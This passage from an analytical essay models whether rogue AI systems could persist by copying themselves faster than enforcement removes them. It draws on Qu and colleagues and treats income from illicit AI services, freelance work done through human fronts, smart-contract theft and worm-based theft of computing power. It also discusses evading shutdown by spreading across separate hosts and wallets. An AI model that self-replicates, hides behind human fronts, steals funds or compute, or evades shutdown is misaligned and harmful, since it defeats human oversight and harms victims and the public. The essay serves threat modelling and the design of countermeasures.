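Qu and colleagues also describe this as a race, in which agents persist if they create copies faster than enforcement removes them. In the starting case, each copy can fund 0.3 new copies a month, and enforcement removes a quarter of all copies each month. Dividing 0.3 by 0.25 again gives 1.2.

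The formula helps test the claim that human demand would support rogue AI systems regardless of enforcement. In the starting case, a copy must survive at least three and a third months to replace itself. Among services run by people, the original WormGPT closed after about two months, while EvilTokens operated for at least seven before Microsoft acted. If rogue AI services had similar lifetimes, enforcement could determine whether they spread or died out.

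The claim is more plausible if copying is cheap. If a new copy costs $1,000 and the surplus is $3,000 a month, a copy can pay for another in about ten days. Court orders usually take longer to prepare, so authorities would have to rely on hosting companies and AI companies that could close accounts within days. They could also try to raise the cost of copying. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases and making fully automated participation in online services more expensive.

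Even cheap copying could not produce unlimited growth, because the copies would compete for the same customers. Suppose customers spend $280,000 a month, the most that Muah.AI could have earned from its users, and each copy costs $10,000 a month to run. The market could support at most 28 copies, even if every customer left the human sellers. Before the market reached that limit, competition would probably push prices towards cost and reduce the $3,000 surplus.

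Mistakes could limit growth too. If a copy has a 1 percent chance each day of an error that ends its business, it will survive 100 days on average, or about 3.3 months. In the starting case, it would fund slightly less than one new copy in that time, even without enforcement.

The average lifetime also doesn't show how many copies a single action could stop. If they all used one hosting company, one court order might shut them down together. If they shared a wallet, whoever controlled or froze it could stop them all from paying their bills. Copies with separate hosts and wallets would be harder to stop all at once, but each would need its own accounts, which would make copying more expensive.

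A population that can't replace itself could still persist if people kept launching new systems. Suppose that each copy lasts two months and funds an average of 0.6 others, and that people launch ten a month. Each launch would eventually lead to an average of 2.5 copies, including the first, so about 50 would be running at any time. Enforcement would keep their number small without eliminating them. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that central control affects how common such agents are, not whether they can exist. Their argument parallels the weaker claim about illegal markets, and it doesn't show that enforcement has no effect.

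### Other ways for a rogue AI to earn

The demand for unrestricted AI would matter less if a rogue AI could make more money elsewhere, such as through lawful freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as game development and architectural design, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5 percent for the best agent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. The figure is more than a year old, so it probably understates what current agents can do.

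Those projects do not require an agent to find clients, pass identity checks or get paid. But an AI that could do even half of such work well enough would have far more to sell than erotic role-play or help with fraud. If it could find a person or company to front for it, it might earn its income from customers who did not know they were dealing with a rogue AI. Shutting down criminal AI services would then do little to reduce that income.

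Simpler work may not pay enough. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, computing would cost $168 for the week, leaving $32 for everything else. An AI might also begin with lawful work and then move into illegal sales because they paid better. Qu and colleagues think that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

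Theft requires no customers. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* describes a simulation in which two AI models searched 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. Each model found two previously unknown flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476 for one of the models, GPT-5, which would have left a profit of $218. In another test, on contracts that real attackers had already exploited, models produced attacks worth $4.6 million in total. A rogue AI could therefore go a long time with almost no profit and then steal enough from one contract to run for years. But it would be competing with human thieves and with defenders who can use the same models to find the flaws first.

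A rogue AI could also steal computing power. Scientific American reports that researchers built a worm around a freely available AI model and tested it in an isolated virtual environment. If a rogue AI spread this way outside a laboratory, it would pay no rent and could keep running without income. It would need computers powerful enough to run its model, and their owners might notice the extra load and remove the AI. The growth condition would then depend on how quickly the AI found new machines and how quickly owners cleaned the old ones, rather than on human demand for unrestricted AI.
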